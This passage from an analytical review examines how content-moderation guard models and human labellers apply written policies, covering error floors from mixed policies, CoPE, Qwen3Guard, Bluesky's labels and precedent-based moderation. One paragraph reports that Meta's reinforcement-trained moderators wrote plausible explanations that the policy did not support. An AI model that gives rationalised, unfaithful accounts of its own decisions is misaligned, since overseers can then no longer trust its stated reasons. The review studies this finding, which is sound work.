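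On the conferral account, the factual labels would be evidence of the base property, and the verdicts would be closer to the conferred status. The account therefore easily fits the gap, but so do the other two explanations, and the experiment doesn't favour any of the three.

The results undermine a common way of making training data, in which developers collect labels for features and then calculate violations from them. This is risky when the features are matters of degree. Among meals whose features the factual group disagreed about, up to 63 per cent got significantly different verdicts from the two groups, compared with 37.8 per cent of all meals. A rule against twenty listed words would leave much less room for doubt, and presumably for a gap between the two groups' verdicts.

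### Would better rules close the gap?

One could object that the codes were badly written. If the school replaced "high sugar content" with "more than 20 grams of sugar per serving" and gave labellers the nutrition figures, both groups would read the same number. The high agreement under Röttger's detailed guidelines also suggests that much disagreement comes from vague instructions.

That experiment didn't test whether guidelines narrow the gap between factual answers and verdicts. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same detailed guidelines and asking one whether each post meets the criteria and the other whether it breaks the rule. If the gap disappeared, vagueness was probably necessary for it. If people still found fewer violations when asked about the rule, better drafting alone wouldn't be enough to close the gap.

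Detailed policies also work less well on a larger and more varied set of posts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers applied Twitter's own hateful conduct policy to 540,000 tweets, with three people labelling each one. The labellers agreed only moderately, though more often about extreme hate.

A sharper boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts would settle some disputes between annotators. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators disagreed about 48.7 per cent of 15,383 training posts. In the test set, they disagreed about 67.9 per cent of the posts labelled offensive and 35.5 per cent of those labelled normal. Only 42.6 per cent of the disputes in the test set were purely between "hateful" and "offensive", so sharpening that boundary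 would leave most of the others unresolved.

When people disagree about safety ratings, the remedy depends on the cause. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) analysed 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They fitted a simple set of rules to each person's ratings to see what that person was responding to. Some people had misunderstood the task and marked conversations unsafe because of what the user wrote, when they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions could fix that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing a harmful request or correcting a false claim, and the policy didn't specify whether this was acceptable.

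One more sentence in the policy would settle the second question, but somebody has to decide what to write. Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a policy often means choosing between people's values. The labellers may then agree because the drafter has made that choice for them. Agreement makes the labels easier for a machine to learn, and a developer can keep rewriting a policy until its labels agree.

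The people a policy is meant to protect may still reject the result. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) compared raters trained on a safety policy with 637 people chosen to balance age, gender and ethnicity. Both groups judged 1,000 AI-generated images paired with their prompts. By majority vote, the policy raters marked 24 per cent of the pairs as unsafe, but they missed many that the larger group considered harmful, especially those involving bias. The team had deliberately favoured images on which the policy raters disagreed, so those raters would probably miss fewer in an ordinary sample.

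## Classifier experiments in which the same text is judged under different policies

Labels may agree closely with each other under one policy and still contradict the labels given to the same texts under another. When they do, a classifier that sees only the text can't match every label in a mixture of the two sets, and a short calculation gives its minimum error rate.

### The error floor

Suppose policies A and B give different labels to a share *d* of the items in a dataset. A share *w* of the labels comes from A and the other 1 − *w* from B, and nothing in an item reveals which policy its label came from. Where the policies agree, a classifier can always be right. On a disputed item, it is wrong with probability 1 − *w* if it answers as A would, and with probability *w* if it answers as B would. As with the mixed labels on the Eastwick post, it does best by following the majority, so

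error ≥ d × min(w, 1 − w)

If two policies disagree on 20 per cent of items and each supplies half the labels, the classifier gets at least 10 per cent of the labels wrong (0.20 × 0.5).

The effect on F1 can be larger. Suppose a narrow policy prohibits 100 of 1,000 posts, and a broad one prohibits the same 100 and 200 more. If half the posts, chosen at random, are labelled under each policy, about 200 will be labelled as violations. A classifier that flags only the 100 and one that flags all 300 both have an accuracy of 90 per cent, but their F1 scores are about 0.67 and 0.80. No classifier given only the posts, and not the policy applied to each, can have an expected F1 above 0.80.

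The floor disappears if the text reveals which policy was used to label it. If all of A's labels are on tweets and all of B's are on chatbot prompts, a classifier can learn to tell tweets from prompts and apply the matching policy. Its test score would then be better than the formula's limit, but this would not help an operator who wants both kinds of text judged by one policy.

A classifier that receives the policy has no such floor if the policies determine a label for every item, but it still has to use the policy.

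### Qwen3Guard's third label

Few datasets record the policy behind each label, so the Qwen team assigned its "controversial" label without comparing policies. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the team split its training data in half and trained two models on one half, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones. Changing this ratio shifts a model's threshold for calling text unsafe. Both models then labelled the other half, and the team marked items as controversial if the models disagreed about them. It then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

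The report says that doubling the proportion of safe examples made a model more permissive, as one would expect, but later says that the strict model had the extra safe examples. The team probably swapped the two descriptions by mistake. The controversial labels would be the same either way, because they depend only on whether the models disagree.

This method finds items near a model's decision boundary, which may not be the items on which real policies differ. If every label on posts like the Eastwick one came from the broad policy, both models would confidently flag that post, and the method would never count it as controversial.

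Even so, the label captures some real differences between benchmarks. On Aegis, the largest version scores an F1 of 91.4 in the strict setting, which counts controversial items as unsafe, and 76.0 in the loose one. On ToxicChat, a collection of messages from chatbot users, it scores 68.9 in the strict setting and 82.8 in the loose one. A low score on either benchmark may therefore reflect a difference in policy rather than a weak guard. A mid-sized version without the third label scored 86.1 on Aegis and 71.1 on ToxicChat. With the label, it scored 90.9 on Aegis in the strict setting and 80.9 on ToxicChat in the loose one.

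The choice of setting also affects comparisons between guards. The largest version averages 86.2 over seven English prompt benchmarks in the strict setting and 86.3 in the loose one. The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 because it counts the better setting on each benchmark. PolyGuard-Qwen, a competing guard with only one setting, averages 87.0. An operator that knows its own policy could reasonably choose a setting in advance, but the Qwen team chose the setting for each benchmark after the scores were known.

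The settings matter much less when the guard judges a chatbot's answers than when it judges users' prompts. On the Beavertails answers, for example, the two scores are 86.6 and 85.5. The Qwen team suggests that some benchmarks allow borderline prompts because the chatbot may still answer them safely, while others block them at the start. If so, part of the disagreement is about when to intervene rather than about what is harmful.

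Developers can also mistake a difference of policy for an error. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on another guard, concludes that most of the guard's apparent misses were wrong labels in the benchmarks. Some of those labels may be mistakes, but others could be wrong under HaloGuard's rules and right under the benchmark's. The two cases are hard to tell apart when the benchmark's policy is unpublished.

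### How CoPE learns from contradictory labels

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a small policy-conditioned classifier designed to follow the words of whatever policy it receives instead of relying on a general sense of what looks hateful. The training method, *contradictory example training*, shows the model the same text many times under different policies, with different correct labels.

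Suppose one policy protects place of origin and a second is identical except that it omits those words. The Eastwick post appears twice in the training data, labelled 1 with the first policy and 0 with the second. A model that ignores the policy must get one of them wrong, so training rewards basing the label on whether those words are present.

The method needs policies that give clear answers, because a model could meet a vague rule against "offensive content" by guessing what most people find offensive. The team prepared its policies and labels as follows:

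1. A person drafts a policy with a definition, a list of what it covers, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples.
2. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, rewrites the policy in different words with the same meaning, and a person tidies up the result.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4, labels the same texts under each wording.
4. People review only the texts whose two labels differ. They keep the label that fits the policy better and revise the policy to remove the ambiguity.
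5. The team repeats the process until one set of labels, scored against the other, has an F1 above 0.9.

For each of seven harm areas, the team began with a moderately strict policy and wrote four more, ranging from very permissive to very strict. In some areas it also made three to five small variants of each, for instance by removing one protected group. That produced roughly 15 to 25 policies per area. The team held back some policies and some texts for testing.

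The paper gives F1 scores for five of the areas and for Ethos, a hate speech dataset from other researchers. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, and ShieldGemma is a Google guard model with fixed categories.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 80 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | not covered |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 78 |
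| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 52 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 82 |

Harassment is the exception. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the data were inconsistent or the category is harder to classify. It may be harder because harassment often depends on who is writing to whom and how many times, which a single text may not show. GPT-4o flagged only 17 per cent of the harassment violations, but everything it flagged was a violation, so it seems to have applied a much narrower definition of harassment.

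### Interpretation or memorisation

Chakrabarti and colleagues conclude that CoPE learned to interpret policies instead of memorising them. The scores rule out the crudest kind of memorisation, since neither the test policies nor the test texts were in the training data. But the test policies came from the same process as the training policies, had the same layout, covered the same harm areas and differed from them mainly in strictness or in a few listed items. A model could do well by estimating how strict a policy is and checking which groups it names. That requires some reading, but much less than a policy with an unfamiliar structure would.

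A model can also do well on the test without using the policy if the policies rarely disagree. If the variants for an area gave the same label to 95 per cent of the texts, a model that ignored the policy could be right about almost all of them. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't report how often the variants agree, so we can't calculate how well such a model could score. They also didn't test CoPE with the policy removed or with the wrong policy attached, which would have been a more direct check.

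Ethos was meant as an external test. CoPE scored 84 on it, which led the team to suggest that the model generalises well to unfamiliar policies. But Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, two guard models with fixed categories, scored 83 and 82 on the same data. A guard model can evidently do well on Ethos without using a new policy, so CoPE's score doesn't show that it used the one it was given.

The paper in one place describes the 0.9 threshold as agreement among human readers, but the procedure measures agreement between two runs of SafetyKit. If SafetyKit misinterpreted both wordings in the same way, the labels matched and no one reviewed them. CoPE's scores therefore partly measure how well it reproduces the labeling tendencies of SafetyKit, which is built on GPT-4.

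Selecting for clear policies also leaves out the hardest part of moderation. The team excluded rules that depend on a writer's intentions or the truth of a claim, and it kept revising whatever produced conflicting labels. As a result, the training data contained little of the open texture of ordinary rules, which moderators often handle by following earlier decisions. This may be acceptable to an operator, who can treat it as a reason to write clearer policies. But the results are evidence only about harm categories that someone has managed to write down precisely.

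Chakrabarti and Willner also have a commercial interest in the result. Their company, Zentropi, requires a commercial licence for the version of its newer model that handles images (Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*). But anyone can download and test the original CoPE. The text version of the newer model, which the online safety organisation ROOST (2026) announced in May, is also open. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* describes it as much better at following customers' policies.

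### Deleting, adding and rewording rules

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested directly whether guards respond to particular rules. They took conversations that violated a policy and deleted from the policy only the rules that each conversation broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained on user-defined policies, gave that verdict in only 36 per cent of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model with no guard training, gave it in 64 per cent, or 82 per cent when it reasoned step by step first.

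A model that seldom flags anything can score well on this test, since it calls most conversations safe with or without the rule. Qwen3-4B's F1 with the full policy was only 26.9, so its 64 per cent may be misleading. When it reasoned first, its F1 was 55.1, close to DynaGuard's 56.6, which makes the contrast between 82 and 36 per cent more convincing. Shuffling the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7 to 74.2 per cent, although the policy still prohibited the same things. Li and colleagues were presenting a rival guard, but these results suggest that DynaGuard often judged whether a conversation looked bad instead of whether it broke a listed rule.

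Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, got better results with a simpler change. Their system looks up the relevant parts of a hate speech policy and passes them to a language model along with the post. They added Trump voters, homeless people and furries (fans of human-like animal characters) to the policy's list of protected groups, then removed one group at a time. The system correctly allowed 97 to 99 per cent of posts about the removed group.

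Removing one group from the policy also made the system miss more attacks on another. With all three groups protected, it caught 94 per cent of the attacks on Trump voters. That fell to 86 per cent after the researchers removed furries and 85 per cent after they removed homeless people, although the rule about Trump voters had not changed. The researchers, who work for the company that sells the system, suspect that overlapping terms in the policy caused the drop. An operator that edits one line would therefore need to test the others again. The test posts came from templates that name the target, so they don't show how the system would handle coded references to a group.

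A guard should also ignore wording changes that don't alter a rule's meaning. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave four small language models records of what AI agents had done and asked whether each agent had behaved safely under a written policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32 and 71 per cent of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, so the models were clearly using the policy. But rewording the policy also changed up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts, not counting the changes that occurred when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Three annotators had checked that each rewording kept the original meaning.

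In Weng and colleagues' figures, real changes had several times the effect of cosmetic ones, which seems inconsistent with their statement that the models reacted to both with "comparable strength". Rewording caused no extra changes of verdict in GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger and newer model, so this weakness may be fading. But if an operator uses one of the smaller models, a lawyer's stylistic edits could still change whose posts are removed.

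A guard that cites the policy to explain its verdict hasn't necessarily followed it. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta trained models on three of the company's own moderation tasks by rewarding correct verdicts. They found that the models increasingly wrote plausible explanations to fit the label, even when the policy in the prompt didn't support them. When the reward depended only on the verdict, explanations also shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Deleting a rule and checking whether the verdict changes is a better test than asking the guard for its reasons.

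Some developers now include such changes in training. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes training examples in which a policy's permissions, thresholds or exceptions change while the recorded conduct stays the same, and others in which only the conduct changes. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a text and image guard whose rules operators can edit while it is in use.

### Policies unlike those in training

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated familiar policies from unfamiliar ones. Their test pairs 265 images with policies for settings such as social media, family services and medical education. For instance, a medical site may allow nudity that a family service blocks. All but three images violate some policies and are permitted under others, so a guard model can't succeed by recognising generally unsafe images.

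Three AI models recorded factual features of each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon, and a program applied the policy to those features to produce the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment gave a reason to distrust labels made this way, but people who judged these images directly agreed with 88 to 90 per cent of the labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Policy families seen in training | Held-out policies |
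|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard, larger version | 86.3 | 69.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, smaller version | 86.6 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, a general Google model | 70.1 | 78.3 |
| Llama Guard 4, a guard with fixed categories | 52.0 | 50.7 |
| People | 88.0 | 90.0 |

On familiar policies, both versions of PolicyShiftGuard came close to human accuracy. On held-out policies, accuracy fell by 16 points for the larger version and 25 for the smaller one. People and Gemini both did better on the held-out policies than on the familiar ones, so greater difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. Some of the training still carried over, since the general model from which the larger version was built scored only 50.7 per cent on the held-out policies, close to chance.

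Tests by a guard's developers may also overstate how well it adapts to new policies. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that its method lets a guard apply policies it was not trained on. Song and colleagues tested the resulting model on their own held-out policies and measured an accuracy of 51.0 per cent.

In two studies of text guards, training on one kind of policy likewise did little to improve performance on others. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports that training on ordinary safety data raised a model's F1 from 41.0 to 79.6 on the WildGuard benchmark, but only from 26.7 to 33.3 on a test with custom rules. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policies from one benchmark's training set raised the guard's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3 but barely changed its scores on two others.

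General models compete well with guard models at applying new policies. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that a second, unrelated guard of the same name scored 88.2 on policies its developers had held back, while Gemma 4, a much larger Google model with no guard training, scored 88.8. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) report an average F1 of 0.85 on two custom-policy tests for a small guard from the chip company NVIDIA, against 0.83 for the best competing guard. Much of the ability to apply a new policy may therefore come from general skill with language, and guard training may mainly make that ability cheaper and faster to use.

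The hardest test so far is *SafePyramid*, in which Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots and asked which of a policy's rules each conversation broke. At the easiest level, each rule applies independently of the others. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions. For example, one rule requires a chatbot to say that its guidance about using a person's posts isn't legal advice. An exception waives this requirement if the user faces an urgent deadline, but the chatbot must then tell the user to stop collecting data until lawyers approve. The hardest level rewrites the policy in invented terms that are defined within it.

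The figures below are the percentage of cases in which a model named exactly the right set of rules. The second row is calculated for a hypothetical model that judges each rule correctly 96 per cent of the time, with independent errors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a guard model that reasons about whatever policy a developer supplies (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*).

| | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
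|---|---|---|---|
| Average rules per policy | 16 | 29 | 33 |
| Imaginary model, 96% right on each rule | 52 | 31 | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, whole policy at once | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

GPT-5.5's score falls from 54.0 to 35.3 per cent when exceptions are added. The imaginary model's score falls by about as much simply because it has more rules to get right, so GPT-5.5's fall need not mean that it has trouble with exceptions. With invented terms, however, GPT-5.5 does only half as well as the imaginary model. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, whose results are in the table, handles exceptions when given each rule with the relevant context, so its main difficulty seems to be combining the parts of a long policy. It still struggles with invented terms when given the rules one at a time.

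Some of the apparent errors may be in the labels, which other AI models chose by majority vote. Experts agreed with just over 90 per cent of the labels they reviewed. Zhang and colleagues invented the policy terms so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew, and they don't suggest that companies do the same. With a real policy, a guard can draw on what it has learned about how people use a word such as "harassment". This helps when the policy uses the word in its ordinary sense, but it can mislead the guard when the policy defines the word unusually.

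## Records from live platforms: enforcement decisions and changes of policy

Moderators on live platforms decide cases that no researcher designed, but few platforms publish the decisions. The social network Bluesky does, in a public log of the labels that its moderation service attaches to posts. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 10.7 million of these labels from 2025.

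### What a moderation log records

Most Bluesky labels restrict a post without prohibiting it. Bluesky allows consensual adult content, for example, but hides it or puts a warning in front of it, depending on the label and the user's settings. Of the labels in the study, 7.3 million were "porn" and 2.2 million were "sexual".

On Bluesky, software applies labels such as "porn" and "self-harm", while people handle rudeness, intolerance and threats. The median "porn" label arrived 7.1 seconds after the post, and the median "rude" label 8.4 days after. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that a commercial classifier called Hive scores each image, and Bluesky's software adds the "self-harm" label if the relevant score is at least 0.96. A model trained on those labels would mostly learn to predict whether Hive's score reaches the threshold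 Bluesky chose.

The log is also incomplete. Singh and colleagues judged 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 random ones by Bluesky's published definitions. They agreed that 83.7 per cent of the labelled posts were harmful. In the random sample they found 27 harmful posts, of which Bluesky had labelled only six, a recall of 0.22. With so few harmful posts, the true recall could be much higher or lower, but Bluesky clearly misses many harmful posts.

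A missing label may mean that a moderator allowed the post, or that nobody looked at it. Suppose a forum receives 100 insults about home towns and 100 about race. Users report race more often, so moderators review 90 of the racial insults and only 30 of the others. They flag 80 per cent of what they review in both groups:

share labelled = share reviewed × share flagged on review

The log then shows 72 violations about race and 24 about home towns. A model that treats every unlabelled post as permitted would learn that the forum allows most insults about home towns, although its moderators are equally strict about both. The log alone is not enough to separate the effects of the rule, the moderators' strictness and the selection of posts they saw.

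### Written policy or past decisions

Majumdar and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the audit, compared two ways of telling a model how to moderate Bluesky. In the first, the model received about 3,000 words of policy: definitions of the labels, the community guidelines and detailed rules. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' internal rules, so the team based the detailed ones largely on Hive's documentation. In the second, it received only the short definitions, ten posts that Bluesky had given each label, and ten harmless posts.

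The team tested the models on 4,000 real posts, many with images. Two members judged each post by Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled their disagreements. On randomly chosen posts, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, had an F1 of 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with examples. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Gemini's scores are consistent with it catching 16 of 24 harmful posts by either method, so the gap may come from a single extra false alarm.

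These scores measure agreement with researchers who read the rules, not with the platform's decisions. The study's other figures allow a rough comparison with those decisions. One set of 1,000 posts contained only posts that Bluesky had labelled, and another contained similar posts that it had not labelled. The table gives the percentage of each set that the models flagged. The figures for the written policy are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision and recall.

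| | Labelled by Bluesky, model given policy | Labelled by Bluesky, model given examples | Left alone, model given policy | Left alone, model given examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91 | 91 | 38 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 | 93 | 96 | 41 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 96 | 41 | 52 |

A model that copied Bluesky perfectly would flag every post in the first set and none in the second. Examples brought Gemma and GPT slightly closer to that result on the first set but moved them further from it on the second, so past decisions were no better than the written policy at reproducing what Bluesky did. The second set is a poor test of imitation, though, because moderators may never have seen those posts, and the researchers judged 35 per cent of them harmful.

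The choice of examples mattered more, and typical examples of each label worked best. When the team supplied the past cases most similar to the post under review, the average false-positive rate on random posts rose from 13.6 to 28.7 per cent across ten models. This is surprising, since lawyers also look for the closest precedent. One likely reason is that the models saw close matches for all nine harm labels, while the harmless examples came from organisations such as newspapers, universities and government bodies. A crude joke would then resemble examples of several violations but none of the harmless examples.

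In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) avoided this problem on a version of the same dataset. They retrieved the five most similar posts, safe or unsafe, and used the researchers' judgments as the precedents. The F1 of Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability instead of text, rose from 73 to 79.

They also separated the effect of written rules from that of precedents. Given all 41 of Facebook's hate speech rules, Jev picked the right rule, or correctly found no violation, in 29.4 per cent of cases. Adding five similar decided cases raised this to 51.6 per cent. On two tests with Reddit communities' rules, the gains were about 12 and 5 points. But once Jev had the precedents and a fixed list of possible answers, adding the full wording of the rules made almost no difference on any of the three tests (changes of −1.4, −0.1 and −0.1 points).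 With precedents, a second model, Laya, gained 9 points on the Facebook rules, gained about 1 on one Reddit test and lost about 1 on the other.

Decided cases therefore gave Jev information that the rules' wording did not. This is some evidence for treating practice as the thing to learn, but it is weakened because the precedents and test labels in each dataset came from the same source, so copying the labellers' shared habits would also raise Jev's score.

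*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) reports that models matched 84 to 98 per cent of Bluesky's labels. On rudeness, the models agreed with Bluesky 84 to 91 per cent of the time, about as often as the human moderators in the study agreed with each other (83 to 92 per cent). A higher score on rudeness might only mean that a model had picked up one moderator's preferences. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, found that a model matched individual moderators more often on topics specific to their community, possibly because it had the community's rules. The study found no such advantage on borderline content such as subtle trolling.

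### Four systems and three reclaimed slurs

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how moderation systems treat reclaimed slurs like the nickname that Eastwick's residents use among themselves. Their sample had 300 posts, 100 each for a slur against Black people, one against gay men and one against women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. About 59 per cent of the posts counted as reclaimed and the rest as derogatory.

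| System | What its policy covers | Treatment of reclaimed uses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | content that demeans or dehumanises people over personal characteristics | often flagged, almost always as hate |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | hate speech, including racial slurs, but not positive references to a protected group | flagged too often |
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | content that expresses, incites or promotes hate or harassment | often received raised hate or harassment scores |
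| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | "toxic language and hate speech", undefined | flagged every time |

WildGuard's accuracy was 0.37, lower than the roughly 0.41 it would have reached by flagging all 300 posts. Across all the systems tested, including four general-purpose models, agreement with the community's judgments (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest for the slur against Black people, where almost every system did worse than chance.

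The written policies explain little of this. A friendly greeting between members of a group doesn't demean anyone, so Llama Guard's flags conflict with a plain reading of its definition. ShieldGemma's policy could support either verdict, since it names racial slurs but also permits positive references to a group. WildGuard's verdicts can't be checked against its policy, because the policy doesn't define the category and the system doesn't report which category a post violated.

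ShieldGemma takes policy text along with the post, so Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the slur against women, it fell more for derogatory posts than for reclaimed ones. The added statement seems to have made the system more lenient in general without enabling it to tell the two uses apart.

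Part of the difficulty comes from the test. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group. The moderation systems did not have this information in the basic test, although the same words can be affectionate from one speaker and abusive from another. Chance and Chang also decided that every derogatory use should be flagged, although a policy might allow some of them. WildGuard's developers built it to classify requests to chatbots, so its result is a better argument against using it on social media than against the system itself. Still, a platform that used it would silence many of the people its hate speech rule is supposed to protect.

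### Two revisions

On Tuesday 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it "Hateful Conduct". The new version permits "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation", and Meta gives political and religious debate as a reason. A post calling gay people mentally ill, which had violated the policy until the day before, was now allowed, while the same post about Catholics was still a violation.

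On the same day, Meta announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, and that it would generally wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. Suppose removals of insults to gay people then fell by half. The new exception could explain the fall, but so could the reduced scanning, or users who stopped reporting posts they expected Meta to keep. Users may also have started to write more such posts once they heard of the change. To isolate the effect of the rule, researchers would have to ask moderators to apply both versions to the same set of posts.

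Anthropic's blanket ban on campaign content ended on 15 September 2025, which changed the status of some requests in the same way. A request for a truthful leaflet supporting a council candidate broke the old policy but was acceptable under the new one.

### Moderation by precedent

Besides supplying the new text to a policy-conditioned classifier, an operator can respond to a revision by correcting the labels on old cases. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe a system from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, that follows policy changes without retraining any model. It works in four steps:

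1. A model called NoteCap summarises a post in a fixed format and keeps the phrases most relevant to a possible violation.
2. A second model turns the summary into a list of numbers, so that the system can measure how similar it is to earlier cases.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each case has its own similarity threshold and votes for its label only if the new post is similar enough.
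4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case qualifies to vote, a person reviews the post.

When the policy changes, moderators search the library for affected cases and relabel them. Both models stay as they were.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 RedNote posts about conflict between men and women, which 20 expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They simulated a policy change by adding four exemptions, one of which covers factual statements about a particular person that don't generalise to a whole sex. Under this exemption, a woman's accurate complaint about her former husband could drop to a lower risk level with its wording unchanged. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table gives average precision and recall over the four levels, in per cent.

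| | Precision / recall, original policy | Precision / recall, revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |
| Class-RAG, a trained classifier that also retrieves cases | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |
| General model given the written policy | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 |

CaseLaw lost less than two points, while the two trained classifiers lost between 11 and 14. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the fine-tuned model on the revised labels. If they didn't, the comparison shows that relabelling a library is a quick way to update a system, but not that it beats retraining on the new labels. The test also covers only one simulated revision, so we don't know whether errors would build up over ten real ones.

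Moderators interpret the new rule when they relabel the old cases, and the system extends their decisions to similar posts without having to interpret the rule itself. It learns a new g for each policy rather than a general f(p, x). Its success suggests that these risk levels have a pattern that persists when the policy changes, at least when people redraw the boundary case by case. The general model's weak scores when given the written policy suggest that the text alone left much of that boundary unclear, though a stronger model might have done better.

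A library taken straight from a live platform would probably perform worse. CaseLaw's average F1 was 83.8 with the full 40,000 cases, but 64.0 with only 1,000. It fell to 69.5 when three-quarters of the cases had near-duplicates, and to 69.3 when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest. Bluesky's log is far more unbalanced than that, with "porn" or "sexual" making up about nine labels in ten. A new category would also start with no precedents.

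### Equal scores and different verdicts

Two equally accurate classifiers can make different mistakes. If each is wrong about 100 of 1,000 posts, they may disagree about as many as 200. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, studied classifiers that differed only in their *random seed*, a number that sets the starting point for training. For about 30 per cent of the texts, changing the seed could change whether the text was classified as toxic. That figure includes every text on which any of the classifiers disagreed, so any two of them would have disagreed about fewer.

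The classifiers sometimes gave conflicting labels to texts that human annotators had labeled unanimously, so ambiguity in the texts can't explain all of the conflicts. Conflicts were also more common for texts that mentioned LGBTQ topics than for texts tagged as hostile to women or men. If a platform let such a classifier remove posts automatically, some users would lose posts because of a number unrelated to the policy. On the conferral account, those posts would still be violations, which is a difficulty for that account.

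The classifiers in that study were small by today's standards. Newer models still vary, though the evidence is less direct. When Lu and colleagues replaced NoteCap with three recent general-purpose models and ran each one five times on the same posts, the five most similar precedents changed for between 8 and 23 per cent of posts, depending on the model and the type of post. Overall precision and recall hardly changed. Different precedents don't always produce a different verdict, but an operator who looked only at the overall scores would not notice that the grounds for individual decisions had changed.

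Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed about individual posts even though both had the full policy and their F1 scores matched, at 0.52 on random posts and 0.92 on posts Bluesky had labelled. One post said that "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma classified it as a threat, citing the rule against promoting violence, while Qwen classified it as safe, citing the protection for provocative political opinion. Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each dispute, and they agreed with each other only a little more often than chance (a kappa of 0.27).

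An operator could train several classifiers and send the posts they label differently to human reviewers. This would correct the errors on posts that people find obvious. For the post about punching Nazis, it would mostly replace conflicting labels from the classifiers with conflicting labels from the reviewers.
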